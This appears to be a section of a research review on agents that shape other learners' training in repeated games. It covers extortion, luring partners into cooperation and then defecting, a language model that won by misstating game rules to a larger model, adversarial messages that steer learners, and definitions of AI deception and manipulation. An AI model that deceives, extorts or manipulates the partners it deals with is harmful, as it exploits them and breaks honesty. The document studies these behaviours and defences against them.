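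In another version, the researchers listed the two moves in the opposite order, and the shaper scored 3.99 to the learner's 0.02. This is not strong evidence of shaping, because both models began by cooperating in about 99% of rounds. In some runs neither changed. The researchers then added a temporary bonus for trying both moves, which is listed only among the shaper's settings. Without teaching the learner anything, the shaper only had to discover that defecting scored higher against a partner that cooperated almost every time and seldom tried an alternative. An ordinary learner with the same bonus might have discovered this too, but the researchers report no such comparison.

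### Changing what the shaper wants

Garcia Segura and colleagues also tested whether the same method could lead to cooperation. In the Stag Hunt, two naive learners averaged 1.30 each, because 90% of runs ended with both hunting hare. With a shaper, all runs ended with both hunting stag, and each player averaged 3.96. As in Lee and colleagues' version of the game, a selfish shaper had no reason to aim for any other outcome. The shaper got the learner to hunt stag despite the risk of doing so alone.

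They then changed the prisoner's dilemma so that mutual cooperation gave the shaper 6 points instead of 3. The learner's payoffs stayed the same, so it could still gain a point in any round by defecting against a cooperator. Two naive learners again settled on mutual defection. The shaper and its learner cooperated almost throughout, scoring 5.88 and 2.86.

In the original game, the learner ended up with 0.10. Changing a single number in the shaper's payoffs turned near-total exploitation into near-total cooperation. But 6 points is well above the 4 the shaper could get by exploiting its partner, so it no longer gained by defecting. The experiment doesn't show how a shaper would behave if its payoffs gave a little weight to its partner's welfare but it could still gain by defecting.

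The researchers considered rewarding the shaper for the sum of both players' payoffs, a more natural definition of caring about the group. They point out that this shifts the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and the learner defects. In any single round, the sum is higher if the shaper cooperates, whatever the learner does. Over a whole trial, though, the shaper could raise the sum by withholding cooperation until the learner reciprocates. Lu and colleagues' M-FOS did achieve full cooperation when it maximised the players' average reward, so the problem doesn't rule out rewarding the shaper for the joint payoff.

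### Larger models and free text

In these experiments, each language model produced one letter at a time in a game with two moves, without reasoning in text or sending messages. The learner could hardly adapt within an episode because its prompt contained only the last outcome. The results therefore concern adaptation through changes to weights, not the in-context adaptation that Weis and colleagues exploited. Garcia Segura and colleagues acknowledge that larger models might be better at shaping or harder to shape, and that conversation could change the outcome in either direction.

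In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) let their agents talk. In their game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each round. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values a coin at 10 points while the other values it at 1. They exchange one message each and then make their claims at the same time. If both claim everything, they split the coins equally and average 27.5 points each per round. If they tell the truth and the player who values the coins more takes them all, they average 50 each.

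The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model to maximise its own score against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI. The small model pulled ahead after about 50 training steps, and its lead then grew. It sometimes misstated the rules, for example by claiming that scissors beat rock, and the large model accepted the claim and asked for fewer coins. GPT-OSS-120B was set to a low level of reasoning, which may have made it easier to fool. More importantly, its weights were frozen, so the small model exploited an existing weakness and did not shape its partner's learning.

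Another of their experiments comes closer to shaping. They trained an agent with Advantage Alignment, the method Duque and colleagues used in their climate simulation, and froze its weights. They then trained a new model against it to maximise the new model's own reward. The new model learned to cooperate, because the frozen agent punished greedy claims and returned to sharing when its partner did. One language model's behaviour determined what another learned through its weight updates. The experiment used free text and a model more than three times the size of the one in ShapeLLM. As in The Good Shepherd, the influence came from a fixed policy, and here it benefited both agents.

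*Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) extended LOLA's approach to larger models, adding a version of its look-ahead term that takes less computation to the training of models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models practised two word games. In one, a speaker helps a listener identify an object with as few clues as possible. In the other, an attacker tries to get a defender to say a secret word. After training on both games with the added term, the larger model averaged 64.3 on a set of unfamiliar strategy games, compared with 62.1 when trained with PPO.

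This is a modest gain in strategic skill, not evidence of shaping. During training, a single set of weights played both roles, so there was no separate learner to influence. In the tests, the models' partners were not learning. Each word game is also either fully cooperative or fully competitive, so neither has the mix of shared and conflicting interests that would let a player choose whether to exploit its partner.

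Commercial bargaining would be a more realistic test. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a trained 30-billion-parameter model moved from naive bargaining to sophisticated persuasion and captured more than twice the share of available gains that much larger general-purpose models captured. But this measures what an agent can extract during a negotiation, which doesn't require its counterpart's weights to change. None of these experiments trains a selfish shaper on the weight updates of a larger partner that learns from conversation, so it is unknown whether ShapeLLM's results would hold in that setting.

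Text can control a model's weights with great precision when its writer has enough access. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a text generator so that training another model on its output would change that model in a chosen way. In one demonstration, ordinary training on the generated examples embedded a QR code in the other model's weights. The generator's training used exact calculations of how each example would affect the other model, which require access to that model's internals. The other model also learned by imitating the text it received, not by pursuing rewards of its own. A shaper in a game, by contrast, has to influence its partner through moves that the partner evaluates by their payoff, and it sees only how the partner behaves afterwards.

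## When do shaping agents end up cooperating?

In nearly all the experiments so far, a shaper played a partner that couldn't shape it in return. When both players are shapers, they often end up cooperating, even though each maximises only its own reward. Some researchers therefore see the ability to exploit learners as a route to cooperation. Their argument has good support in small games, but it assumes neither side has a large advantage in shaping the other.

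### M-FOS against itself

Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS agents against each other in the prisoner's dilemma, and each averaged −1.01 per round, close to the score for full cooperation. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.09. By the end of training, the M-FOS agents were mostly playing something like tit-for-tat, cooperating with each other but ready to answer defection with defection.

Training two shapers together is less reliable than training one against naive learners. Each shaper treats the other as part of its environment, repeating the naive learners' mistake one level up, and the result then depends heavily on the shapers' initial policies. Lu and colleagues dealt with this by slowly lowering the probability that an M-FOS agent played a naive learner, rather than another M-FOS agent, from one to zero. Each agent therefore learned to exploit naive learners before it faced other shapers.

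M-FOS agents also did well together in two other games. In Chicken they averaged −0.01 each and hardly ever crashed, whereas pairs of LOLA agents crashed in most rounds. In the Coin Game each scored 20.56 over a trial, compared with 4.25 for each of two naive learners. M-FOS had scored 44.26 against a naive learner in the same version of the game, more than twice its score with another M-FOS agent. That higher score therefore probably came from exploitation, unless the two M-FOS agents fell well short of full cooperation.

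### Why two extortioners become more generous

Meulemans and colleagues explain this kind of cooperation in three steps. A shaper does best against a naive learner by extorting it. When two extortioners train against each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation. In a population with both naive learners and shapers, the naive learners make it unprofitable to always defect, and the other shapers make it unprofitable to keep extorting.

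The second step is the least obvious, but a simplified case shows how it can work. Suppose two extortioners both cooperate in the first round. After that, each always defects if the other has just defected, and returns cooperation with a fixed probability, *a* for the first player and *b* for the second. Over a long game, the first player's total gain compared with mutual defection is

(1 + 2*b* − *a*) / (1 − *ab*)

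With an extortion factor of 3, both probabilities are 5/7 and each player gains only 3.5 points over the whole game. Every failure to return cooperation provokes another defection, so both players soon defect permanently.

The first player's total rises with *a* whenever *b* is above one half, as it is for every extortion strategy. If the first player raises *a* to 6/7 while *b* stays at 5/7, its own total rises to about 4.1 and the other player's to about 5.2. The second player has the same reason to become more generous, and once both are at 6/7, each gains 7 points. As both probabilities approach one, the players approach tit-for-tat and cooperation lasts longer.

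An extortioner makes cooperation its partner's best reply, so when both players extort, each gives the other a reason to cooperate more. Neither has to anticipate the other's learning at this stage. In their version with five-number policies, Meulemans and colleagues used the ordinary gradient update when two shapers met, the same update that leads naive learners to mutual defection. The outcomes differ because agents that have practised on naive learners react strongly enough to make cooperation worthwhile for their partner, which random starting policies seldom do.

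To test this, the researchers first trained agents against naive learners until the agents learned to extort them. They then had these agents play each other, and the extortion policies turned into cooperative ones.

### Why the population has to be mixed

Meulemans and colleagues also trained agents in groups from the start, without separate stages. Groups that contained both naive learners and shapers reached cooperation, but groups of shapers alone ended up defecting. The researchers attribute this to the fact that shapers don't update their weights during a trial. An agent surrounded by shapers never sees a partner learn, so it gets no evidence that rewarding cooperation would lead to more of it.

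In a group that also includes naive learners, even shaping agents that begin by defecting almost every time learn to cooperate. For an agent that always defects, the first change that increases its reward is to sometimes cooperate after a round in which only its partner cooperated. This rewards a naive learner for cooperating, which teaches it to cooperate more often. The shaping agents learned this quickly, but took longer to start cooperating in the first round, which does little to shape a naive learner. Once they had stopped defecting unconditionally, cooperating in the first round began to increase their reward when they met each other, and they moved to full cooperation.

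Tit-for-tat isn't stable in these groups either. Agents that started with it drifted towards policies that taught naive learners to cooperate faster, although they still cooperated fully with each other.

The same account explains why pairs of LOLA agents cooperate when they look one or two updates ahead but do badly when they look 20 ahead. Each agent simulates a naive learner that starts from its partner's current policy. After one or two simulated updates, that learner still plays much like the partner, so the agent has to consider that it faces another extortioner. After 20, the simulated learner differs so much from the partner that only the incentive to extort remains. Both agents then try to extort each other and score poorly.

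Meulemans and colleagues raised these scores by mixing in the ordinary gradient, which treats the partner's present policy as fixed. They used none of it for one or two look-ahead steps and 60% for 20 steps. This supports their explanation, because adding the pressure they said was missing had the effect they predicted.

Naive learners may be necessary for reaching cooperation but not for maintaining it. M-FOS agents had no naive partners by the end of training and still cooperated. A group of only shapers can therefore cooperate if its members trained with naive learners first.

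### Tests with larger networks

The results with five-number policies relied on exact gradients, which an agent could compute only if it knew its partner's policy. Meulemans and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with recurrent networks that learned from sampled play. Each trial consisted of 20 episodes of ten rounds. On average, three quarters of an agent's partners were naive learners and the rest were other shapers, and the agent was not told which kind it was facing.

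Agents trained with the researchers' rule, COALA-PG, in a group that included naive learners cooperated with each other. Without the naive learners, the agents defected, as in the simpler version. The whole group also defected when the same networks used M-FOS's gradient rule, which gives too much weight to the current episode. COALA-PG corrects this by dividing the current episode's reward by the number of games the naive learner plays in parallel.

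They then tried a game called CleanUp-lite, in which cooperating takes a series of moves. Two agents share a small grid with a river on one side and an orchard on the other. An agent earns a point for each apple it picks, but patches of dirt keep appearing in the river, and apples stop growing when there are three or more. Each agent would rather pick apples while the other cleans. Either agent can also zap the other, which usually freezes it for five steps.

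In mixed groups, COALA-PG agents earned more with each other than agents trained by the other methods did. They divided the cleaning more evenly and zapped each other less. However, each naive learner in these groups started as a copy of one of the shapers, because a trial lasted only five episodes, too short to learn the game from scratch. The experiment shows that the method can work in a more complicated game when the naive learners already know how to play it.

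### Cooperation through in-context learning

These experiments separate naive learners, which update after every episode, from shapers, which update only after a whole trial. Weis and colleagues found that agents could learn to cooperate without this division. Their agents play separate games of 100 rounds, and all update their weights in the same way. Each agent plays half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy made of five randomly chosen probabilities. The agent doesn't know which kind of partner it has and must infer this from the moves.

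Agents learned to cooperate with each other whether they were trained with A2C, a standard gradient method, or Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), the researchers' own method. A PPI agent trains a network to predict how games will continue. Before each move, it uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds for each option, then slightly raises the probability of the option that scored better. It later retrains the network on the games it has played.

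Weis and colleagues then reproduced the process in stages. First, they trained an agent against only the random fixed strategies and froze its weights, which produced the agent mentioned earlier that still adapts during play. Second, they trained a new agent against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. Third, they took two agents that had learned extortion and trained them against each other. Within each game, each agent drew the other into cooperating more, and the weight updates then reinforced that cooperation.

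In the full mixture, the fixed strategies force the agents to adapt during play. This makes them vulnerable to extortion, and their attempts to extort each other lead to cooperation.

How much the new agent gained depended on the training method. Weis and colleagues, like Meulemans and colleagues, add two points to every payoff used earlier, so mutual cooperation gives 1 and mutual defection gives 0. The PPI extortioner averaged about 0.9, slightly less than mutual cooperation would have given it, so it did not exploit its partner in the sense used here. The A2C extortioner averaged about 1.25. Since the two payoffs in a round never total more than 2, its partner got at most about 0.75, which counts as exploitation.

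The researchers suggest that the frozen PPI agent may have been harder to exploit, or that A2C may have found a better way to exploit its partner. They describe the PPI agent's play as more regular extortion, while the A2C agent, which earned more, seemed to have learned a complicated strategy aimed at its particular partner.

The third stage was also less reliable with A2C. Pairs of extortioners moved towards cooperation at first, but some later returned to defection, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

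Two changes to the full mixture of partners led to mutual defection. In the first, the researchers told the agent at the start of each game which fixed strategy it faced, or that its partner was another learner. In the second, they removed the fixed strategies and trained the agent against a single other learner. The first change is more informative because the agent still met the same range of partners but no longer had to identify them. An agent that knows it is playing another learner can defect from the start without adapting, which leaves its partner nothing to shape, so the extra information made both agents worse off. The second change is harder to interpret for PPI because the researchers also replaced the games in its initial training data with random moves.

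### Shapers that meet as strangers

The shapers in these experiments learned to cooperate by training against each other. Khan and colleagues also took shapers that had trained only against naive learners and paired them in the grid version of the prisoner's dilemma. The agents' weights stayed fixed, although Shaper and M-FOS could still adapt through memory. The scores are averages per episode.

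| Pairing | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Shaper and Shaper | 16.48 | 16.48 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | 16.25 | 16.25 |
| Good Shepherd and Good Shepherd | 0 | 0 |
| Shaper and Good Shepherd | 28.61 | 20.23 |
| Shaper and M-FOS | 7.32 | 5.08 |
| Good Shepherd and M-FOS | 1.91 | 1.35 |

Two naive learners scored 5.56 each in this game. Two Shapers scored about three times as much each, but less than a Shaper paired with a naive learner, where both scored above 21. When Shaper played M-FOS, Shaper did only slightly better than the two naive learners, and M-FOS did slightly worse.

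Two Good Shepherds scored exactly zero in every run. Agents in this game earn nothing until they have both collected a coin and met, so the two Shepherds may never have completed a meeting. A Good Shepherd has no memory, so it can't change its approach when its partner doesn't respond as a learner would.

Agents that have practiced shaping naive learners do not necessarily cooperate with each other. Shaper and M-FOS each did well when paired with a copy of itself, but they did badly when paired with each other, perhaps because the copies shared habits that the other design lacked. The results come from only five runs per pairing, but the differences between pairings are much larger than the variation between runs.

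### When one side is weaker

The argument that extortion leads to cooperation assumes that each agent can influence the other, but they may not need to be equally skilled at it. Meulemans and colleagues trained a COALA-PG agent together with an agent that used M-FOS's less effective gradient rule, again with naive learners in the mixture. The COALA-PG agent averaged 0.850 and the M-FOS agent 0.853, where mutual cooperation gives 1. The better training method gave no advantage, and the M-FOS agent cooperated even though agents trained with its rule defect against each other.

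Timing may be more important. Both of these agents update only at the end of a trial, so neither can observe and exploit changes in the other's weights during the trial. LOLA updates after every episode, as a naive learner does. Meulemans and colleagues expect that a COALA-PG agent would extort LOLA, because it could practise on many fresh LOLA agents while LOLA would never observe its updates. They considered the contest unfair and didn't run it. M-FOS's earlier exploitation of LOLA supports their prediction, although M-FOS managed this with only one of its two optimisers. These results suggest that shapers cooperate with partners that learn on the same timescale and can exploit those that learn faster, even if those partners are also trying to shape them. But the evidence for cooperation is weak, because it comes from one pairing in one game.

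Shapers that cooperate with each other may still exploit naive learners. With five-number policies, they can hardly treat naive learners differently from other shapers. To cooperate fully with another shaper, such an agent must always cooperate after a round of mutual cooperation, whereas an extortioner must sometimes defect after such a round. A naive learner that has learned to cooperate with the agent therefore also gets the full benefit of mutual cooperation. But an agent with a long memory could recognise a naive learner from how its play changes between episodes, extort it, and still cooperate with other shapers.

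The mixed-population experiments don't measure whether this happens. Meulemans and colleagues use the naive learners as practice partners and reset them after each trial. They report how well the shapers do with each other, but not what the naive learners earn. The exploitation they show with recurrent networks comes from agents trained only against naive learners.

The COALA-PG paper does report naive learners' rewards in one experiment, a version of CleanUp-lite in which the shaper trained only against naive partners. Those partners did more of the cleaning than the COALA-PG agent, but earned more than they did with agents trained by other methods. A naive learner can earn more by sharing a cleaner river with an agent that exploits it than by competing over a dirty one. However, this experiment only compares shapers with each other, so it doesn't show whether the naive learners would have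 been better off without one.

In the experiments of Weis and colleagues, the weaker partners are the fixed strategies. A simplified calculation suggests that agents learn to defect against most of them. Suppose a partner reacts only to the agent's last move, with one random probability of cooperating after the agent cooperates and another after it defects. Cooperating is the better reply only if the first probability is more than one half higher than the second, which happens in one case out of eight. In the other seven, the best reply is always to defect. Weis and colleagues did observe high rates of defection against fixed strategies that didn't resemble tit-for-tat. The training that leads these agents to cooperate with each other therefore also teaches them to take advantage of partners that don't retaliate.

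The group experiments by Souly and colleagues come closest to showing what a population of shapers does to naive learners. In their prisoner's dilemma, the Shapers could coordinate with each other, but this did not protect the few remaining learners.

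## Is a shaping agent deceiving its partner?

M-FOS played tit-for-tat until a naive learner was cooperating reliably, then began to defect in some episodes. Most people would call this deceit in a business partner, but deceit normally involves an intention to mislead and a victim who believes something false. It isn't obvious that a small neural network can have such an intention, or that a learner with five adjustable probabilities can have a belief. Some researchers have therefore defined deception in terms of behaviour.

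### Deception with and without intention

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a philosophical definition, in which to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver doesn't share. Its definitions of "belief" and "intention" come from *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, by Ward and other colleagues, and refer only to what agents do.

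- An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the statement was false.
- An agent intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. If the outcome were certain to happen anyway, the agent would be willing to use the other policy.
- One agent deceives another about a statement if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the statement, and the first agent does not believe it.

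Their example is a game between a defender and a possible attacker. The defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the defender knows which. It either holds its ground or retreats, and the attacker sees this before deciding whether to attack. The attacker wants to attack only a weak defender. The defender gets 2 points if it isn't attacked. It also gets 1 point for doing what suits its type, which is holding its ground if strong and retreating if weak.

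In equilibrium, the defender always holds its ground, and the attacker attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak defender gets 2 points if it holds its ground and 1 if it retreats and is attacked. It would retreat and get 3 points if the attacker were certain to stay away, so it holds its ground to prevent the attack. When the defender is weak, the attacker stays away, as it would if it had seen that the defender was strong, whereas it would have attacked if it had seen weakness. The attacker therefore falsely believes that the defender is strong. The weak defender's behaviour meets the definition of deception, even though neither agent makes a statement.

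*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang et al., 2025), a survey of the field, defines deception without reference to intention. The definition comes from the study of animal signals, and a signal can be an action as well as a sentence. A signal is deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that differs from the sender's and responds rationally to it, and that response benefits or could benefit the sender. The survey uses three signs to distinguish deception from an error that happens to benefit the sender: the signal becomes more likely when it benefits the sender more, it recurs in similar situations, and changing it experimentally changes what the receiver does.

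Other definitions are narrower. *Deception in Social Learning* (2021), a review of agents that influence each other's learning, quotes one that requires "false communication" that tends to benefit the communicator. A shaper that only makes moves would not meet this definition unless its moves count as communication. But the review also counts it as deception when an agent deliberately convinces others that a suboptimal strategy is in their best interest. M-FOS does something close to this to a naive learner.

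### Manipulation and hard bargaining

An agent can influence another unfairly without making it believe anything false. For example, someone who wants to stop a friend from boarding a plane can mention recent crashes that really happened. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe manipulation in terms of four factors: whether the system has an incentive to influence someone, whether it intends to, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. They treat deception as a special case of manipulation.

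Carroll and colleagues use covertness to separate manipulation from persuasion and coercion. In both persuasion and coercion, people know that someone is influencing them, but they accept the influence only in persuasion. Coercion leaves their judgement intact but removes every acceptable option except one. Covertness doesn't mark the boundary exactly, since *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) points out that a guilt trip can be manipulative even when its target sees what is going on.

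Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma is closer to coercion or hard bargaining than to deception. The partner still gains from the deal, and knowing exactly how the extortioner plays doesn't give it a better option.

Whether extortion harms the partner depends on what the partner's outcome is compared with. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition under which an action harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. A partner that cooperates with an agent using an extortion factor of 3 gets −1.57 per round, which is worse than it would get with a fair cooperator but better than with another naive learner. The learner that M-FOS pushed to −2.14 did worse than it would have with either of them.

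### The argument that luring is deception

The pattern of cooperating first and defecting later meets the behavioural test for intention. The shaper gets one point less per round by cooperating than by defecting. If the learner were certain to cooperate anyway, the shaper would defect from the start and get 0 per round instead of −1. It therefore cooperates to influence the learner.

Some kinds of exploitation fail this test. In the simplified version of matching pennies, the shaper shows heads because the learner currently shows heads more often, and the shaper would make the same choice if the learner never changed. The learner's response sets up the shaper's next win, but the shaper doesn't choose heads for that reason.

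An honest tit-for-tat player and a shaper that will later defect both intend their partner to cooperate, so intention alone doesn't distinguish them. In both cases, the partner cooperates as though it believed that its cooperation would keep earning cooperation in return, but that belief is false only when the other player is the shaper.

One difficulty is that a naive learner's policy has no input for information about the shaper's future play, so the learner couldn't act on that information. But Sahbane and colleagues judge what an agent believes by how it would adapt if its situation were different. A learner trained with reliable warnings of defection would learn to defect when warned. On this reading, the learner has a false belief, and the shaper has intentionally caused the decision that follows from it.

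The three signs that Chen and colleagues propose also seem to be present. M-FOS uses tit-for-tat while the learner still needs encouragement, then switches to defection when that yields more reward. Its high average score against many fresh learners suggests that the pattern recurs. The closest evidence for the third sign is that Khan and colleagues' Shaper cooperated less when its partner stopped learning and cooperation could no longer change the partner's policy.

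Nobody told M-FOS to mislead its partner, but that doesn't rule out deception. *AI Deception* (2023), an earlier survey with the same short title, describes several systems that learned to mislead others while being trained for another task. Pluribus, a poker program from Meta, bluffed human players into folding. Meta wanted CICERO, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, to be largely honest, but the survey describes it as an expert liar.

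Training only on reward may still matter when people assign responsibility. Dharna and colleagues report that M-FOS's researchers did not expect the complex strategies it found. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that a system's intention could be inferred from its designers' aims or from its foreseeable effects, and compares the second approach to negligence. Under the second approach, the designers of the first such shaper might have had an excuse, but anyone who trains a selfish shaper now can foresee that it may lure its partners and then defect.

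### The argument that the learner is only slow

A naive learner stores no prediction of what its partner will do. Its learning rule treats the partner as fixed, so the shaper exploits a mistake it didn't cause. This makes it hard to call the shaping deception, even under Chen and colleagues' definition, which leaves out intention but still requires a signal to change a belief.

Most of the shaper's gain also comes after the learner has had a chance to discover the defection. The one-number learner from the earlier example, with a learning rate of 0.1, is fully cooperative when the shaper begins to defect in every round. Compared with continued cooperation, the shaper gains 1 point per round in the first episode, then 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 in the next four. Only the first gain, a third of the total, depends on surprise, because the learner has experienced at least one full episode of defection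 before the others. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first episode accounts for only about 4% of the total.

Under the behavioural definition of belief, slow learning can look like false belief. After one episode of constant defection, the learner still cooperates 90% of the time, much as it would if it believed that the shaper would reciprocate. But a faster learner with the same experience would already be defecting, so the supposed false belief reflects the size of the learner's steps, not what the shaper has revealed or concealed. If slow learning counts as false belief, almost any strategy that benefits from it can count as deception.

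Some of the most one-sided results look even less like deception. Khan and colleagues' Shaper and Garcia Segura and colleagues' language-model shaper both ended up defecting in about 90% of rounds or more, so their partners experienced plenty of defection. Those partners probably kept cooperating because they explored too little, not because the shaper had hidden anything.

"Manipulation" therefore seems a better general term than "deception" for what these shapers do to naive learners. Surprise has a clearer role when a shaper times its defection for the end of a trial, because the learner has no time to respond. The objection that the learner has no beliefs is also much weaker when the learner is a person, as in the trust experiment by Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan.

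### Messages that carry no new information

The closest experiment on messages is in *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), by several of the researchers who developed M-FOS. The paper studies an adversary that can only add a few numbers to what a learner observes, leaving the rest of the observation unchanged. The adversary can't change the learner's rewards or surroundings, see its actions, or inspect its network. During training, the added numbers follow a fixed rule based on the current situation, so they contain no information that the learner couldn't work out from its ordinary observations.

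"Cheap talk" is the game-theory term for messages that have no direct effect on payoffs. Lu and colleagues compare their setting to tags on content that a recommendation system learns from, or billboards that appear in the training data of self-driving cars. They used four standard test environments: Cartpole, where the learner balances a pole on a moving cart; Pendulum, where it swings a pole upright; Reacher, where it moves a robot arm to a target; and a simplified version of the video game Breakout.

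When Lu and colleagues trained the adversary to lower the learner's reward, learners did far worse during training than those that received random numbers or zeros as messages. When they trained it to help, learners improved faster. In Cartpole, the helpful messages worked better than showing the learner the outputs of a policy that had already mastered the task.

The adversary could also prepare a learner for later control. In Cartpole, Pendulum and Reacher, its messages during training made the learner respond strongly to different messages afterwards. The adversary could then steer the cart, pole or arm towards a goal of its own almost as well as an agent that controlled them directly, even with learners it had never practised on. In Reacher, learners that had received random messages during training were harder to steer, even for an adversary that could practise on the finished learner.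 The adversary therefore had to influence training to gain full control in Reacher.

These results depend on how neural networks learn. Lu and colleagues prove that the messages have no effect on a learner that stores a separate table entry for every situation and starts with no preference between messages. A neural network uses the same weights for every situation, so learning about one can disrupt what it has learned about another. In Cartpole, the harmful messages made updates from early and late in an episode conflict, while the helpful messages made them reinforce each other.

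The harmful messages are hard to describe as deception because they don't give the learner false information. They are more like a distraction that makes studying difficult. The later steering is closer to luring and then defecting, since the learner comes to rely on a pattern that the adversary then changes. But the robot arm's controller still receives its own target's position. Lu and colleagues write of "spurious correlations" and manipulation, which fits the evidence better than saying the learner has a false belief about the target.

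The experiment shows that an agent can shape a learner without playing a game against it or offering it any reward. But Lu and colleagues had to train about 8.4 million learners from scratch to produce the Cartpole adversary. The environments are also simple, and the learner has no reason in any of them to interpret messages as claims.

### False signals and learning partners

A clearer case of deception would involve a shaper that misuses signals with an established meaning and benefits from how its partner learns to respond. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) describes a case with some of these features. The agents belonged to teams with hidden roles, and the red team received a bonus for misleading others about its role. The opposing blue team, which was still learning, took longer to find a winning strategy against deceptive opponents but eventually reached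 the same outcome.

The bonus raised the red team's average score from −8.71 to −7.21, a modest gain that appeared only at the end of training. A third team, green, also became more deceptive although it received no bonus. The researchers suspect that once red had learned to imitate green, green had to hide its identity to avoid attacks from blue. But this isn't evidence about meta-trained shapers, because the bonus rewarded misleading play directly rather than its effect on blue's learning.

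More recent work on language comes closer to studying false statements, though it has less to do with shaping. *Robust Is Salient* (2026) describes Stackelberg Speaker, which uses reinforcement learning to make speakers more persuasive in social deduction games, where players try to work out who is hiding their role. It trains speakers for the persuasive effect of what they say, not for changing how listeners learn. The model that accepted false claims in the Trust-and-Split game had frozen weights, and Garcia Segura and colleagues' agents could communicate only through their moves.

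None of these experiments shows a meta-trained shaper sending false messages to a partner that is learning what the messages mean. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) notes that earlier studies of deception in multi-agent learning mostly used environments where agents could do little to influence one another.

### Evidence that would separate the two readings

If a shaper gains from hiding its next policy, revealing that policy to its partner should remove much of its advantage. If it gains because its partner learns slowly, revealing the policy should make little difference unless the partner also learns faster. The one-number learner shows roughly how large each effect is. In the table, the alternating shaper defects in one episode and plays tit-for-tat in the next, as in the earlier cycle. The slow learner has a learning rate of 0.1, and the fast learner moves straight to its best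 reply. The scores are the shaper's average per round after the pattern settles.

| Partner | Partner sees the next policy in advance | Alternating shaper | Extortion with a factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow learner | No | −0.55 | −0.71 |
| Slow learner | Yes | −0.60 | −0.71 |
| Fast learner | No | −1.00 | −0.71 |
| Fast learner | Yes | −1.50 | −0.71 |

Against the slow learner, secrecy earns the alternating shaper only 0.05 more per round, because even a learner that sees the defection coming moves only a tenth of the way towards its best reply. Against the fast learner, secrecy earns the shaper 0.5 more per round, but the shaper no longer does better than it would by cooperating honestly. Extortion earns the same amount against both learners, with or without secrecy.

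The closest test is M-FOS's match against a partner that saw its next policy. M-FOS still scored better than it would have under mutual cooperation, so full disclosure did not remove its advantage. But Lu and colleagues gave this partner both advance notice and a nearly perfect reply, and trained M-FOS separately against it. M-FOS scored 0.2 less than it did against a naive learner, and that difference therefore combines the effects of secrecy and the naive learner's slowness. A more informative experiment would keep the partner's learning rate the same and change only what it can see.

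A test of this kind has to reveal the right fact. In the game of attack and defence, the attacker can know the defender's whole strategy and still be deceived, because it doesn't know whether the defender it faces is weak. A poker player can also know how often an opponent bluffs and still fold to a bluff. A shaper's partner needs to know how the shaper will play in the next episode.

Researchers could also look for signs that the shaper tracks what its partner believes. *Deception in Optimal Control* (2018) describes an agent whose reward includes a term that depends on the beliefs of an observer trying to learn its intentions. M-FOS has no such term in its reward. Its network might still represent its partner's expectations, but this would be difficult to detect if the partner is a naive learner, whose expectations can't be separated from its current policy.

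A partner that makes explicit predictions would allow a better test. If researchers paired a shaper with one of Weis and colleagues' PPI agents, they could check whether the PPI agent predicted continued cooperation just before the shaper defected. They could then change the PPI agent's predictions without changing its moves before the defection, and see whether this affected how much the shaper gained.

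Sahbane and colleagues have turned their definition into an automatic check for deceptive policies. In two small games, they used it during training to reject such policies, and the agent learned the best honest policy in both. Another method, which removed the agent's ability to influence its partner during training, also prevented deception. But in the second game, the agent could gain only by informing its partner, so with this method it learned nothing useful. A shaper trained this way could neither teach its partner to cooperate nor betray that cooperation. The automatic check avoids this problem, but it examines every possible situation in a one-step game with a partner whose policy is fixed. Applying it to a shaper would mean checking whole trials in which the partner's policy changes after every episode.

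## Which learning agents resist exploitation?

A learner usually can't inspect a shaper's plans, but it can learn in a way that leaves the shaper less to gain. Game theorists have worked out which learning algorithms do this and proved a limit on what a strategic player can earn against them. A learner that holds a strategic player to that limit can still do badly in the prisoner's dilemma, so defences with less proof behind them are also worth considering.

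### Regret and swap regret

Suppose a commuter drives to work on five rainy days and takes the train on five dry ones. The table gives the travel time in minutes for each option.

| | Car | Train | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rainy days (the commuter drove)** | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| **Dry days (the commuter took the train)** | 40 | 30 | 20 |

The commuter spent 300 minutes travelling. Driving every day or taking the train every day would have taken 350 minutes, and cycling every day would have taken 400. Regret is what a learner lost compared with the best single action in hindsight, so the commuter has none. But cycling on the days they took the train would have saved 50 minutes. Those 50 minutes are the commuter's swap regret, which is what a learner lost compared with the best rule for replacing each action it used with another.

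A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, whatever the other player does. A no-swap-regret algorithm meets the same condition for swap regret. Hartline (2026) reviews the standard examples in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*. One example, exponential weights, chooses actions at random but favours those that would have earned more so far. In its simplest version, an action's weight doubles each time that action would have earned a point.

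### How an optimiser beats a no-regret learner

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies how much a strategic player, the optimiser, can gain against a no-regret learner. Its benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most the optimiser could get with a fixed strategy if the learner played its best reply. Under mild conditions, the optimiser can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner by using the same strategy in every round. Whether it can get more depends on the learner's algorithm.

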